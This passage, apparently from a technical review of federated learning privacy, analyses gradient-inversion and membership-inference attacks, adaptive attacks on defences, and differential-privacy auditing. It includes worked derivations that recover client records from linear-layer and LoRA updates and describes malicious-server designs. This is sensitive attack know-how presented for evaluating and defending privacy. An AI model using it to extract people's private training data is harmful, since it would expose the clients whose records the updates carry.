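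Van Rooyen uses the term deficiency for a measure of how closely an attacker with Z can imitate Z′. If the imitation is imperfect, the attacker in deployment can exceed the worst-case bound by at most the deficiency multiplied by the largest possible loss. Weak dependence between records therefore raises the bound only slightly.

For an informed adversary, who knows every record except x₁, the batch gives no protection at all. This attacker computes the gradients of the known records and subtracts them:

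B·g − ∇ℓ(x₂) − … − ∇ℓ(x_B) = ∇ℓ(x₁)

In the linear-layer example with two records, the server received the summed row (1, −1.5, 1.25) and the summed bias entry 0.25. An attacker who already knows the record (0, 4, 1) and its label can calculate its contribution, (0, −1, −0.25) and −0.25. Subtracting this leaves (1, −0.5, 1.5) and 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives the other record, (2, −1, 3). An attacker who knows all but one record can do the same with a batch of a thousand, so the single-example test describes this attacker's situation exactly.

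Both the imitation and the subtraction assume that a record contributes the same gradient whatever else is in the batch. BatchNorm layers, which are common in image networks, break this assumption during training because they rescale values using the mean and variance of the whole batch. The subtraction also works only with a single local step, because after several steps the gradients of the known records depend on intermediate weights that x₁ has influenced and the server has not seen.

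### Extra local steps can leak more

Most researchers expect several local steps to make the attack harder. Besides the hidden intermediate weights, *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) points to the many batches a client processes and to labels and weights that change together from step to step. These factors make the search difficult, but they do not show that the update contains less information about the data.

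The proof for noise does not carry over to multiple local steps either. To imitate a client that takes two steps, an attacker with only the first gradient would have to produce the second, which the client computes from its data. If the first gradient determines the data, the attacker can recover the data and replay the training, so the inequality holds. Otherwise, the second gradient may reveal information about the data that the first does not.

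In a linear layer that receives the raw record, extra steps make no difference. Suppose a client trains on one example x with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts η times the gradient at each step. The input x stays the same throughout and only the δs change, so neuron i's row of weights and its bias change by

ΔWᵢ = −η·(δᵢ⁽⁰⁾ + δᵢ⁽¹⁾ + …)·x  and  Δbᵢ = −η·(δᵢ⁽⁰⁾ + δᵢ⁽¹⁾ + …)

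So ΔWᵢ/Δbᵢ = x after any number of steps, provided Δbᵢ is not zero. With η = 0.1 and δs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the record (2, −1, 3) changes the row by (−0.18, 0.09, −0.27) and the bias by −0.09, and the ratio is again (2, −1, 3). The server can compute this ratio without knowing the hidden weights. Geiping and colleagues found a similar result in experiments with a convolutional network, where 100 local steps on one image did not impair the reconstruction.

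This result depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular alternative to plain SGD, rescales each gradient entry separately. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives Adam's first update for an entry g as η·g/(|g| + ε), where ε is a small constant. Nearly every entry of the update therefore has about the same size, and the simple ratio recovers little more than the gradient's signs. A server that knows η and ε could still solve the formula for g, as long as rounding has not erased the differences between entries.

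Extra steps can reveal more in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and widely used way to fine-tune large models. The client freezes the original weights W and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

z = (W + BA)x

A reduces the d numbers in x to r numbers, and B expands these to the size of the output. Training starts with B = 0, so that the addition has no effect at first. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) writes the gradients of A and B in terms of G, the gradient that the full table would have had. The gradient of B is G·Aᵀ and the gradient of A is Bᵀ·G. For a single input, G is δxᵀ, so

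∂ℓ/∂B = δ(Ax)ᵀ  and  ∂ℓ/∂A = (Bᵀδ)xᵀ

At the first step B is zero, so A's gradient is zero and x appears only in B's gradient, as the projection Ax. Sami and colleagues give 1 to 64 as the usual range of r, while x has 768 entries in a small language model. With r = 4, the server gets four numbers about an input with 768 entries, and infinitely many inputs are consistent with them.

That first step changes B to −η·δ₀(Ax)ᵀ, where δ₀ is the value of δ at the start. At the second step A therefore has a non-zero gradient, and its total change after two steps is

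ΔA = η²·(δ₀·δ₁)·(Ax)xᵀ

where δ₁ is the value at the second step. Every row of ΔA is now x multiplied by some number. Unless all these numbers are zero, the server can read off x up to scale.

Suppose x = (2, −1, 3), the table A has the single row (1, 1, 0), and the model has one output, whose error is half the squared difference from the correct answer. Then Ax = 1. With η = 0.1 and δ₀ = 0.5, the first step changes B from 0 to −0.05 and leaves A unchanged. The input (0, 1, 5) also gives Ax = 1, so an attacker can't distinguish it from x using the projection. The change in B lowers the prediction by 0.05, so δ₁ = 0.45. The second step then changes A by 0.00225·(2, −1, 3) = (0.0045, −0.00225, 0.00675), which is proportional to x. In this example, a simple attack on the two-step update does better than the best attack on the one-step update, so the one-step result is not an upper bound on the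 risk.

It is unclear how much this exception matters in practice. The change in A is proportional to η², so with a learning rate of 0.0001 it is tiny, and rounding or noise could easily erase it. The derivation also assumes one input vector, whereas a language model processes one for every token and mixes them in each row. The gap also exists only at the start of training, because once B is non-zero, a single step exposes x through A's gradient. A tester who wants an upper bound on the leak can therefore start from partly trained tables, where a one-step test no longer understates it.

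Experiments do not settle how the number of local steps affects the attack. Badiya and colleagues attacked LoRA-trained image models whose clients each held 16 images. Their attack's average PSNR rose from 13.1 after two local steps to 13.6 after eight, but the standard deviation was about 1.6, so the rise may be due to chance. The attack scored far higher, 25.9, with one step on one image, but that comparison cannot isolate the effect of local steps because the number of images changed too.

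*MineGrad* extracts whole inputs from LoRA in a single step. This is consistent with the derivation because its server is malicious and its LoRA tables are in a different order. In the paper's equations, an input y enters as a row and is multiplied by B first, giving yᵀBA. B is again zero, but it is now next to the input, and the server chooses A. The gradient of B is then y(Aδ)ᵀ, so each of its columns is a multiple of the complete input. In the standard order, a malicious server could achieve the same by sending A = 0 and a non-zero B, because A's first gradient is (Bᵀδ)xᵀ. The starting values of ordinary LoRA limit the leak at the first step, so a server that can choose those values can remove the limit.

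The attack is designed mainly to separate tokens. The server plants large numbers in the model's position codes so that a different token dominates each column of B's gradient. With r = 4, one block of the model yields four tokens and four blocks yield 16. Using the RoBERTa-base language model, Sami and colleagues recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from all five of their datasets. *DAGER* needs at least as many LoRA dimensions as there are tokens, so it does much worse at this rank.

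An upper bound on the risk from one round also doesn't bound the risk from several. Li and colleagues show how an attacker can combine evidence across rounds by adding up a guess's log-probabilities from each round, and their attacks improve with more observed rounds.

### What a success or a failure licenses

Nearly all worst-case experiments run a particular attack, so their scores enter the argument through another inequality:

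tested attack in the worst case ≤ best attack in the worst case

The risk in deployment is also below the success rate of the best possible attack in the worst case, at least where the chain holds. But it can be higher or lower than the success rate of the tested attack. If a tested attack recovers 60% of single examples and the best possible attack would recover 95%, the deployed system's risk could be 1% or 80%, so the 60% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that risk.

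| | In the worst case | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | One exact update can expose the data behind it, so keeping records on the device is not enough by itself. The risk in a particular deployment may still be close to zero. | The risk is at least this large for clients and data like those in the test. |
| The attack fails | This attack does not work here, as run. A ceiling would need a proof that covers every attack, and a deployment for which the chain holds. | This attack did not work on this system. A better attack might, and so might the same attack on a more exposed client. |

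Most published results belong in the upper left cell, but readers often interpret them as if they belonged in the upper right. The resulting error is small for a hospital network that differs from the test only in batch size, but very large for a keyboard model trained on securely aggregated updates from thousands of phones.

A successful attack in a worst-case setting, however artificial, is still enough to disprove a general claim that data cannot be recovered. Geiping and colleagues used theirs to challenge the view that updates contain less information than the data and that averaging makes the original data impossible to recover. Failed attacks are harder to interpret, as Valadi and colleagues point out, because the search may be at fault.

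### Other reasons to test the easy case

Li and colleagues recommend limiting the attacker's sample data and the number of rounds it can observe when estimating how much danger a realistic attacker poses. For designing a defence, they recommend assuming a powerful attacker who sees the gradients of individual records, because a defence that holds up against that attacker is more likely to be robust. Much of the argument for worst-case tests is that they help in designing defences, which does not require the score to bound the risk from either side.

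Results from one step on one example are easier to compare because the test is easy to reproduce, whereas deployments differ in dozens of settings. Differences between attacks are also clearer when the attacks work. Badiya and colleagues ran three existing attacks on their image model with its added position components. The table gives the average PSNR.

| Attack | One step on one image | Two steps, client with 16 images |
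|---|---|---|
| APRIL | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| GradViT | 16.6 | 13.9 |
| GIAS | 25.9 | 13.1 |

GIAS, which searches among the outputs of a pretrained image generator, performs far better than the other two attacks in the easy setting but worst in the harder one. By LPIPS it is the best of the three in both settings, so the reversal depends on the measure. Still, a ranking from the worst case may not hold for a system with more data and more steps, and a designer who wants to know which attack is most dangerous there should repeat the comparison in that setting.

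Worst-case tests also separate the leak in the protocol from the effect of a defence. When a deployed system resists an attack, the cause could be its noise, its batch size, its number of local steps or secure aggregation. The operator may later change one of these without knowing that the protection depended on it. In the single-image setting, Badiya and colleagues could test defences separately. Their strongest attack scored an SSIM of 0.79 with no defence and 0.77 with clipping alone, but 0.03 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Clipping and noise together also gave 0.03. The noise therefore accounted for nearly all the protection, which a test of the full combination could not have shown.

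Another argument for testing this setting is that a server can store the updates it receives today and attack them years later with better methods. Valadi and colleagues give a small example of an attack that improved using only data the server already had. Models with BatchNorm layers keep running averages of their internal statistics, and clients often send these back with the update. By default, the returned averages are 90% the server's own old values and only 10% the client's, but earlier attacks used them unchanged. Valadi and colleagues noticed that the server can undo this mixing for the mean by computing 10·new − 9·old. On one version of a standard image network, this raised the SSIM of the reconstructions from 0.030 to 0.054, though both scores are low.

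Testing under conditions that are easy for the attacker leaves a margin for improvements in attacks, since an attack that works only under those conditions today may work under harder ones later. But the size of that margin is unknown. A system that withstands today's best attack in the worst case has no guarantee against next year's. Only a formal bound, such as the one differential privacy provides, can rule out attacks that nobody has tried.

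The strongest practical reason to test the worst case may be that some clients are in it. By the formula U = E·N/B, a client with one record that makes one pass over its data takes one local step on one example. If the system adds no noise and the server sees individual updates, this client meets every condition of the test, even if the average client has hundreds of records. An evaluation that reports only averages can easily miss such a client. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) includes clients with different amounts of data, batch sizes and privacy settings.

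A single-example test that averages over ordinary records does not measure the risk to the most exposed client. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues also sample records at random, so they measure average risk. To approximate the worst case, they replace the random records with canaries, which are records crafted for that purpose.

### Does one exposed client mean that all are exposed?

*AEGIS* claims that an attack's success against one client implies that all clients are vulnerable, which is nearly true for some attacks. The linear-layer division works on any client that sends a noiseless update from one example, provided at least one neuron is activated, so success against one such client does generalise to the others.

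The claim fails when clients' data or settings differ in ways that affect the attack. *DAGER*, one of the attacks that *AEGIS* defends against, could fully expose a GPT-2 client with 64 short sentences but recovered almost nothing from one with 64 long sentences. Results can also vary within a single update. When Geiping and colleagues inverted the averaged gradient of 100 images, only a few were recognisable. If the images had belonged to different people, the attack would have exposed only some of those people.

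Such differences can arise even with a malicious server. *MineGrad* manipulates the model to predict one class with near certainty, so that a large error on the client's example exposes its text through the gradient. If the example belongs to that class, the error is close to zero and the gradient reveals only the label. The server can try another class in the next round, but until it does, two clients with the same model and settings have very different exposure.

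A weaker version of the claim still holds. A successful attack on one client shows that the protocol alone does not guarantee protection for the others. Any claim that another client is safe then needs a specific reason, such as a larger batch, added noise or secure aggregation. This is enough to justify building a defence, as *AEGIS* does. To estimate how many clients an attack would expose, a tester has to run it on many clients that differ as much as real ones do.

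## If an attack fails in the easiest setting, is the system safe?

When an attack on a single noiseless gradient fails, either the gradient lacks the information to identify the example or the attack was too weak to extract it. Only a lack of information puts an upper limit on the risk, and a blurred reconstruction doesn't show which explanation is correct.

*Learning to Invert* tested TAG, an attack from 2021, on the gradients of a small language model. TAG recovered 74% of the tokens from the full gradients, but all of them when clients sent only the sign of each gradient entry. Anyone who holds the full gradient can compute the signs and run TAG on those, so the full gradient also exposed every token. TAG missed some of them because the objective for its search was poorly chosen.

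Rounding can also cause a false failure. When Valadi and colleagues attacked YOLOv8-nano, a small network that locates objects in photographs, the quantity the search minimises varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between pure noise and the true image. Single-precision arithmetic, which is common in machine learning, cannot represent differences below about 10⁻⁷ between numbers near 1, and the attack produced a uniform image when using it. In double precision, the attack recovered faint but visible structure. Fan and colleagues likewise attribute the failures of earlier attacks to searches that never converged.

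### A probe that checks whether the search has a signal

Valadi and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. Their server is honest but curious, knows the labels and sees the gradient from one local step, in most tests on a single image. They ran each attack many times with automated tuning, and added a cheaper diagnostic that they call a feasibility probe. The tester, who has the true image x*, draws an image of random noise x₀ and moves in a straight line from one to the other:

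x(α) = (1 − α)·x₀ + α·x*

At points along the line, the tester measures how much a small step towards the true image improves the match with the client's gradient. Each step also removes noise, which might improve the match whatever the picture shows, so the tester compares it with ten random steps of the same length. The random steps add smooth blotches to the image, which are harder to beat than pixel-level speckle.

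The probe's score, the non-specificity rate, is the share of trials in which at least one random step beats the step towards the true image, averaged over α from 0 to 0.9. A rate near 0 means the objective distinguishes the right direction from random ones. If the right direction were no better than the ten random ones, a random step would win in ten out of eleven trials, a rate of about 0.91. A full probe takes about 4,000 gradient computations, roughly a tenth of the computation needed for one attack run.

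The table gives the rates and the outcome of the full attack for three object detectors. BatchNorm layers use statistics from the client's own image in training mode and fixed averages in inference mode.

| Detector | Training mode | Inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97, attack failed | 0.00, faint structure recovered |
| RetinaNet | 0.88, attack failed | 0.68, attack failed |
| DETR | 0.91, attack failed | 0.91, attack failed |

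In training mode, a step towards the true image worsened the match at 52% of the points for YOLOv8-nano, 36% for RetinaNet and 47% for DETR. These rates are all close to chance, so a search that starts from noise has no consistent direction to follow in these models.

RetinaNet's rate drops from 0.88 to 0.68 when its BatchNorm statistics are fixed, which is how developers usually fine-tune it. In that mode, the objective does single out the true image over roughly the last 30% of the path, so an attacker who started with a good guess might get further than one who started from noise. DETR's two modes are identical. Clients would normally train YOLOv8-nano in training mode, but the successful attack did not use that mode.

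Valadi and colleagues describe the probe as a screen rather than a proof. It tries only ten of a vast number of directions, along one line that a real search need not follow. None of the models it flagged as non-specific proved open to reconstruction, but the study tested only attacks that match gradients. A gradient could identify an image uniquely and still give a step-by-step search no guidance, just as a combination lock opens with only one combination but doesn't show whether a guess is close.

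A failed reconstruction in the worst-case setting does not limit how accurate membership inference can be, because the client's update can still contain information about its example. Suppose the server already has a photograph and wants to know whether it is the client's only example. The server can compute the photograph's gradient at the known weights and compare it with the one the client sent. Unless rounding or randomness in training hides the match, this comparison shows whether the photograph is the client's example, even if every attempt at reconstruction fails.

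### Which image models resisted, and how firmly

Small design choices can decide whether an attack works. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of the image network ResNet-18 with the same depth and width. The pre-activation version normalises its values and applies the ReLU before each convolution, the operation that scans the image for local patterns. The original, post-activation version does so afterwards. With batches of 16 small photographs in training mode, the attack recovered recognisable structure from the pre-activation version and nothing meaningful from the other. In inference mode, the post-activation version leaked too.

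SSIM barely registers this contrast. The best score on the resistant version, 0.041, was higher than the worst on the vulnerable one.

The researchers then attacked five modern classifiers in their standard form, at a resolution of 224×224 pixels and a batch size of one.

| Model | SSIM | What was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Traces of colour |
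| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost only noise |

Even Swin-T's reconstruction degraded to noise when the batch held two images. But all five results come from one photograph, which the researchers chose from five candidates because Swin-T exposed it most. A different model might have exposed another photograph more than Swin-T did. The probe can't corroborate these failures either, because its random steps are too weak to compete at this resolution. It gave a rate of 0 for every model, including the resistant ones.

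It worked better on versions of the same models adapted to small photographs, where MaxViT-T had a rate of 0.76. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T had rates of only 0.09 and 0.01, yet attacks on them failed. To find out why, Valadi and colleagues started the attack from the true image mixed with varying amounts of noise. The attack reconstructed images accurately from any starting point on Swin-T and SwinV2-T, but on the other three models the result was only about as good as the starting point.

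They interpret this as a sign that many different images fit the gradient about equally well, though they say the experiment does not establish this interpretation. A search that gets stuck near its starting point would produce a similar pattern. Checking how closely the failed reconstructions reproduce the client's gradient could distinguish the two explanations. If they match it almost perfectly, the gradient is ambiguous, and if they don't, the search stopped too early.

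The study excludes malicious servers and attacks with learned priors, meaning models trained on other images that the attacker uses to steer reconstructions toward plausible pictures. The second exclusion matters for the result on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that was the most resistant of the five models. Yet GradViT, a 2022 attack that uses the internal statistics of a pretrained network as its prior, reconstructed photographs of the same size from vision-transformer gradients. Its designers reported that vision transformers leak more than convolutional models. Valadi and colleagues reply that a server may not have such knowledge of its clients' data. That assumption is reasonable for rare medical scans but weak for ordinary photographs, since anyone can download a network trained on millions of them.

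The researchers conclude that reconstruction by gradient matching without learned priors is "improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations". Their experiments support this for the models tested and are a useful correction to demonstrations on outdated networks, but they do not establish an upper bound on what a server could learn. The researchers also warn against applying the conclusion to common medical-imaging systems, whose small networks and low resolutions resemble the setups that leaked. This warning matters in healthcare, where they report that a Swedish project ended after a regulator raised the risk of gradient inversion.

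### Defences that had faced only weak attacks

An attack on a defended system can also fail because it ignores the defence. If the client alters its gradient and the attacker doesn't account for this, the attacker tries to match the wrong target. Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, have broken several defences that looked strong in the early 2020s.

*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) describes tailored attacks on three defences: Soteria, ATS and PRECODE. It treats each attack as an approximation of an ideal one, which would choose the most probable image given the altered gradient. Soteria alters the gradient of only one layer, so an attacker can rely on the others. PRECODE inserts a block that behaves randomly into the network, but according to the framework, the gradient is still consistent with only one input. Attacks that failed against PRECODE had therefore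 missed information contained in the gradient.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, found a similar problem in a system with no defence. The clients made five passes over batches of 16 photographs, and the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues recovered nothing recognisable from the updates. A tester who stopped there might have called the system safe. Yue and colleagues then searched for a smaller version of each image, which cut the number of unknowns from 49,152 to 3,072, and sharpened the result with a network trained on public photographs. These two changes improved the average LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2.

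The new attack also recovered recognisable images when clients rounded every entry to three bits, sent only the largest 5% of entries, or used Soteria or PRECODE. Engineers had designed the rounding and trimming to save bandwidth, and other researchers had credited them with protecting privacy because older attacks failed against them.

An attacker can sometimes work out which defence a client uses without being told. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the defence's settings from the client's gradient. It uses the length of each layer's gradient to estimate the clipping limit, the share of zeros to estimate how much the client trimmed, and the position of the zeros in one layer to identify what Soteria removed. The attack then searches an image generator's outputs for one whose gradient, after the same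 treatment, matches the client's. It produced detailed images where earlier attacks had failed, but a generator can invent convincing detail, so realism alone is not evidence of a leak.

*Learning to Invert* makes it almost automatic to adapt an attack to a different defence, because the attacker only has to prepare new training data. The attacker collects images similar to the client's, computes their gradients at the known weights, applies the defence to those gradients and trains a network to turn the results back into images. The table shows the mean squared error for single photographs on LeNet, a small image network. Lower error is better for the attacker.

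| What the client sends | Search by Geiping and colleagues | Search with an image generator | Learned inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Signs only | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| Largest 1% of entries | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Gradient with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

The generator-based search is the strongest attack on exact gradients, but learned inversion beats it against every defence. A tester who judged the defences using only the best attack on exact gradients would have badly underestimated the leak.

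Learned inversion needs suitable data. The attacker in the table had 50,000 images from the same collection as the client's. With 5,000 it did nearly as well, and with 500 it still beat the older attacks on defended gradients. Its error was very high when it had only images from other categories, until the researchers added synthetic images with similar statistics.

Attacks on noisy gradients are still improving. In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper, Meng, Huang and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. On gradients with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, their attack reached a PSNR of 15.0, against 13.9 for the best earlier attack. They took this figure from the best point in the run, after which the image deteriorates. A real attacker could not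 identify that point without the original image, so the gain over earlier attacks may be smaller in practice.

### A recent defence, with and without an informed attacker

*AEGIS*, the 2026 defence for language models, combines three measures. Clients freeze the attention layers, so that the gradients of those layers are zero. They add noise to every row of the embedding gradient, so that absent tokens no longer leave rows of zeros. They also add noise to the gradients of the MLP layers, the fully connected layers that alternate with the attention layers.

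The stated threat model is an attacker who does not know which defence the client uses. However, a server that receives only zeros for every attention layer would soon see that the client has frozen them. The evaluation also includes attackers who know the defence.

The defence works very well against the uninformed attacker. *DAGER* recovered nearly all the words from most undefended models. With the defence in place, the detailed results in *AEGIS* show ROUGE-1 scores between 0.02 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accompanying text gives a maximum of 0.005, which contradicts them, but recovery is close to zero either way.

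The informed attacker runs *DAGER*'s test on the MLP gradients instead. The table gives its ROUGE-1 scores on Wikipedia text.

| Model | No defence | Attention and embedding measures only | All three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.166 | 0.292 | 0.036 |

The MLP noise stops this attack on the larger model but makes no difference on the smaller one, GPT-2. On GPT-2, the informed attacker scores 0.265 and the uninformed one scores 0.027, so an evaluation without the informed attacker would have understated recovery about tenfold.

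In these runs, clients kept 30% of the true MLP gradient underneath the noise. When they kept none of it in a further test, the informed attacker's scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.03 in all eight settings. But clients train on the same altered gradient that they send, so without any of the true gradient, the MLP layers learn nothing from the data. Clients were still keeping 30% in the comparison where the MLP noise caused almost no loss of model quality.

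An attack called GRAB did better. It matches gradients and needs none of the three patterns that the defence hides. Its score on GPT-2 fell from 0.533 to 0.463 on Wikipedia text and from 0.660 to 0.283 on film reviews, but rose from 0.388 to 0.526 on dialogues. With only three to five sentences per dataset, the individual figures mean little, but they clearly do not show near-zero recovery. *AEGIS* acknowledges that the defence does not fully stop such attacks and has no differential-privacy guarantee. Its proofs show that frozen layers send zeros and that absent tokens no longer do. This rules out particular ways of recovering the data but does not limit what an attacker could learn in other ways.

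### Average records and exposed ones

Even a strong adaptive attack can give a misleading result if the tester averages its success over ordinary records. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue this for membership inference on finished models. They did not study client updates, but the argument applies to any privacy test that reports an average.

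They illustrate it with an absurd defence called "name and shame". It publishes whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. By the usual measures it looks excellent. Those measures count the share of training records that an attacker correctly identifies (the true-positive rate) while wrongly accusing only a small share of outsiders (the false-positive rate). For a dataset D with |D| records, the defence guarantees

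true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + 1/|D|

With 50,000 records, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.002 percentage points and shrinks as the dataset grows, but the named person has no privacy at any dataset size.

Ordinary training produces a milder version of the same pattern. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a standard attack identified about 4% of training images, but it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or an aeroplane without wings.

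Training 20,000 models is impractical for most testers. A proposed alternative requires fewer models. The tester inserts 500 deliberately mislabelled images, called canaries, trains 64 models and measures the attack on the canaries alone. The results closely match those for the most vulnerable natural image. Using the 500 most vulnerable natural images instead gives only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

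Aerni and colleagues applied this method to five defences without formal guarantees, adapting the attack to each one. Earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. The researchers also tested DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise during training, and tuned it to similar accuracy. They reduced the noise so far that the formal guarantee was meaningless, but DP-SGD still protected the most exposed records better than any of the five defences.

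They therefore recommend comparing any new defence with a well-tuned version of DP-SGD. The main comparison in *AEGIS* does not meet that standard, because it tests noise at three fixed levels and uses the same training settings for every defence. The new defence beats all three noise settings, but a better-tuned baseline might close some of the gap.

Gradient-inversion tests usually choose records at random, even when they favour the attacker in other ways. *Learning to Invert* averages its errors over 1,000 random photographs. If an attack had an error of 0.150 on 999 of them and recovered the last one perfectly, the average would still round to 0.150. Valadi and colleagues look for a vulnerable target among very few candidates. If one photograph in a thousand were highly exposed, a random draw of five would include one only about 0.5% of the time.

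The remedy has to be adapted for gradient inversion. Mislabelled images make good canaries for membership inference because a model can fit them only by memorising them. But an attacker who reconstructs images with a learned prior may recover typical images more easily than strange ones, so the most exposed record could be a very ordinary one. Aerni and colleagues say that canaries have to suit the defence and that finding good ones systematically is an open problem.

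Later work has been slow to judge the privacy of client updates by the most vulnerable records. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) supports this approach, but for trained models. A comparable test of client updates would search a large dataset for the records that an adaptive attack recovers best and report those results separately from the average.

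## What changes when noise is added or many clients' updates are summed?

Differential privacy covers even the most exposed records, but a noiseless update cannot satisfy its inequality. Suppose a client's only record is either (2, −1, 3) or (0, 4, 1). At the neuron in the earlier example, it sends the row (1, −0.5, 1.5) in the first case and (0, −1, −0.25) in the second. If S contains only the first row, the client's output falls in S with probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the inequality becomes

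1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

A noiseless update can satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with a finite ε only if δ = 1, and any algorithm meets that standard, however much it reveals. Choosing the batch at random helps only a little. If a record enters the batch with probability 0.1, δ must still be at least 0.1, whereas practitioners usually aim for around 0.00001.

Clipping doesn't help either, because the two rows remain different. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, tested whether clipping without noise at least protects the finished model. They trained 2,000 image classifiers, half of them with one extra image that was blank or mislabelled, and compared the models' errors on that image. With a tight clipping limit of 0.1, the results implied an ε of at least 23.4, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of over ten billion. With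 a limit of 10, the implied ε was at least 41.0, close to 44.0, the most that 2,000 models could have shown.

### How noise limits the best attacker

Suppose two possible updates differ by a vector of length 1, and the client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. An attacker who knows both candidates needs to look only along the line between them, because the noise in all other directions is the same in both cases. This leaves a single number from a bell curve centred on either 0 or 1. The best rule is to guess the second candidate if the number exceeds ½. That guess is right with probability Φ(1/2σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. The attacker's advantage, meaning the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is therefore

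advantage = 2Φ(1/2σ) − 1

The corresponding values of ε and δ satisfy

δ = Φ(1/2σ − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/2σ − εσ)

| Noise σ | Best attacker's advantage | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 0.1 | Above 0.999 | 92 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.5 |

The second row shows why noise that ruins a reconstruction may barely affect membership inference. If a model has a million weights and the gradient has length 1, noise of 0.1 per entry has a total length of about 100, which makes an image much harder to recover. But an attacker who already has a candidate record can compute its gradient and measure the update in that one direction, where the noise is only 0.1. The attacker can then tell, almost without error, whether the client used the record or sent only noise.

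Repeated rounds weaken the protection. If the same two candidates differ by 1 in each of T rounds and the noise is fresh each time, the attacker can average the results, and the advantage rises to 2Φ(√T/(2σ)) − 1. With σ = 4, it reaches 0.38 after 16 rounds and 0.79 after 100.

The leak may grow much less for someone who sees only the final global model, because the noise from later rounds helps hide the traces of earlier ones. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for FedAvg with noisy uploads. Under one schedule of falling learning rates, the factor √T becomes √(2 − 1/T), which never exceeds 1.42. The proof assumes that the loss function is smooth, which is not true of networks with ReLUs. It also covers only the global model, so the full √T still applies to a server that keeps every client's uploads.

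### Auditing

A privacy audit compares two limits on ε. The mathematical proof gives an upper limit, and an attack gives a lower one. The auditor runs training many times with one of two neighbouring datasets, lets the attacker guess which one it was, and counts the errors. If FP and FN are the false-positive and false-negative rates, then ε must be at least

max( ln[(1 − δ − FP)/FN], ln[(1 − δ − FN)/FP] )

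With FP = 0.1, FN = 0.2 and a negligible δ, the second term is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. A careful auditor also allows for chance, which limits what a small audit can show. Even if an attacker guesses correctly 1,000 times out of 1,000, the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 5.60.

If the measured ε exceeds the proven ε, either the proof or the code is wrong. If the two are close, a better proof cannot lower ε much for that kind of attacker. A wide gap may mean that the attack is weak or that the proof allows for attackers that could not exist in that setting.

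Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, explored the gap by giving six attackers increasing power over DP-SGD. The weakest could only query a finished model about an ordinary record. On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4, this attacker identified 1.7% of members and wrongly accused 0.2% of non-members, which gave a measured ε of 0.31. The other attackers, in order, had these powers:

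- inserting a specially crafted record
- also seeing every intermediate model
- changing the crafted record at each step
- inserting a gradient of their own instead of a record
- choosing the entire dataset

Seeing the intermediate models helped only slightly. On a set of shopping records with a proven ε of 2, the measured ε was 0.25 for this attacker, and changing the record at each step raised it to 0.37. Only the last attacker came close to the proven limit, with a measured ε of 3.6 against a proven 4. This required a dataset that the model already labelled perfectly and a learning rate of zero, so that no other record disturbed the signal. The guarantee has to cover this case even though nobody would train a model that way.

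The 2023 study by Nasr and colleagues nearly closed the gap on ordinary datasets. Its attacker sees every noisy update and inserts a canary gradient that is zero except in one entry, where it equals the clipping limit. The attacker then reads that entry in each update, which gives a number from one of two bell curves, as in the example above. Each training step therefore counts as a separate trial, so two training runs are enough.

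The study also used a better formula. The general formula for ε has to hold for every kind of mechanism, so it ignores what the auditor knows about the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of signal to noise is at least

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FP) − Φ⁻¹(FN)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 1, the best attacker has error rates of 31% each. The general formula turns these into an ε of 0.8, but the Gaussian formula gives μ = 1 and so an ε of 4.4, the true value. The difference arises because ε depends on rare, very revealing outputs that an auditor hardly ever sees. The Gaussian formula infers them from the common ones.

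The table gives the measured ε with each formula, using the same statistical method for chance error.

| Proven ε | General formula, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian-based formula, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian-based formula, shopping records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| 8 | 5.07 | 7.09 | 6.94 |
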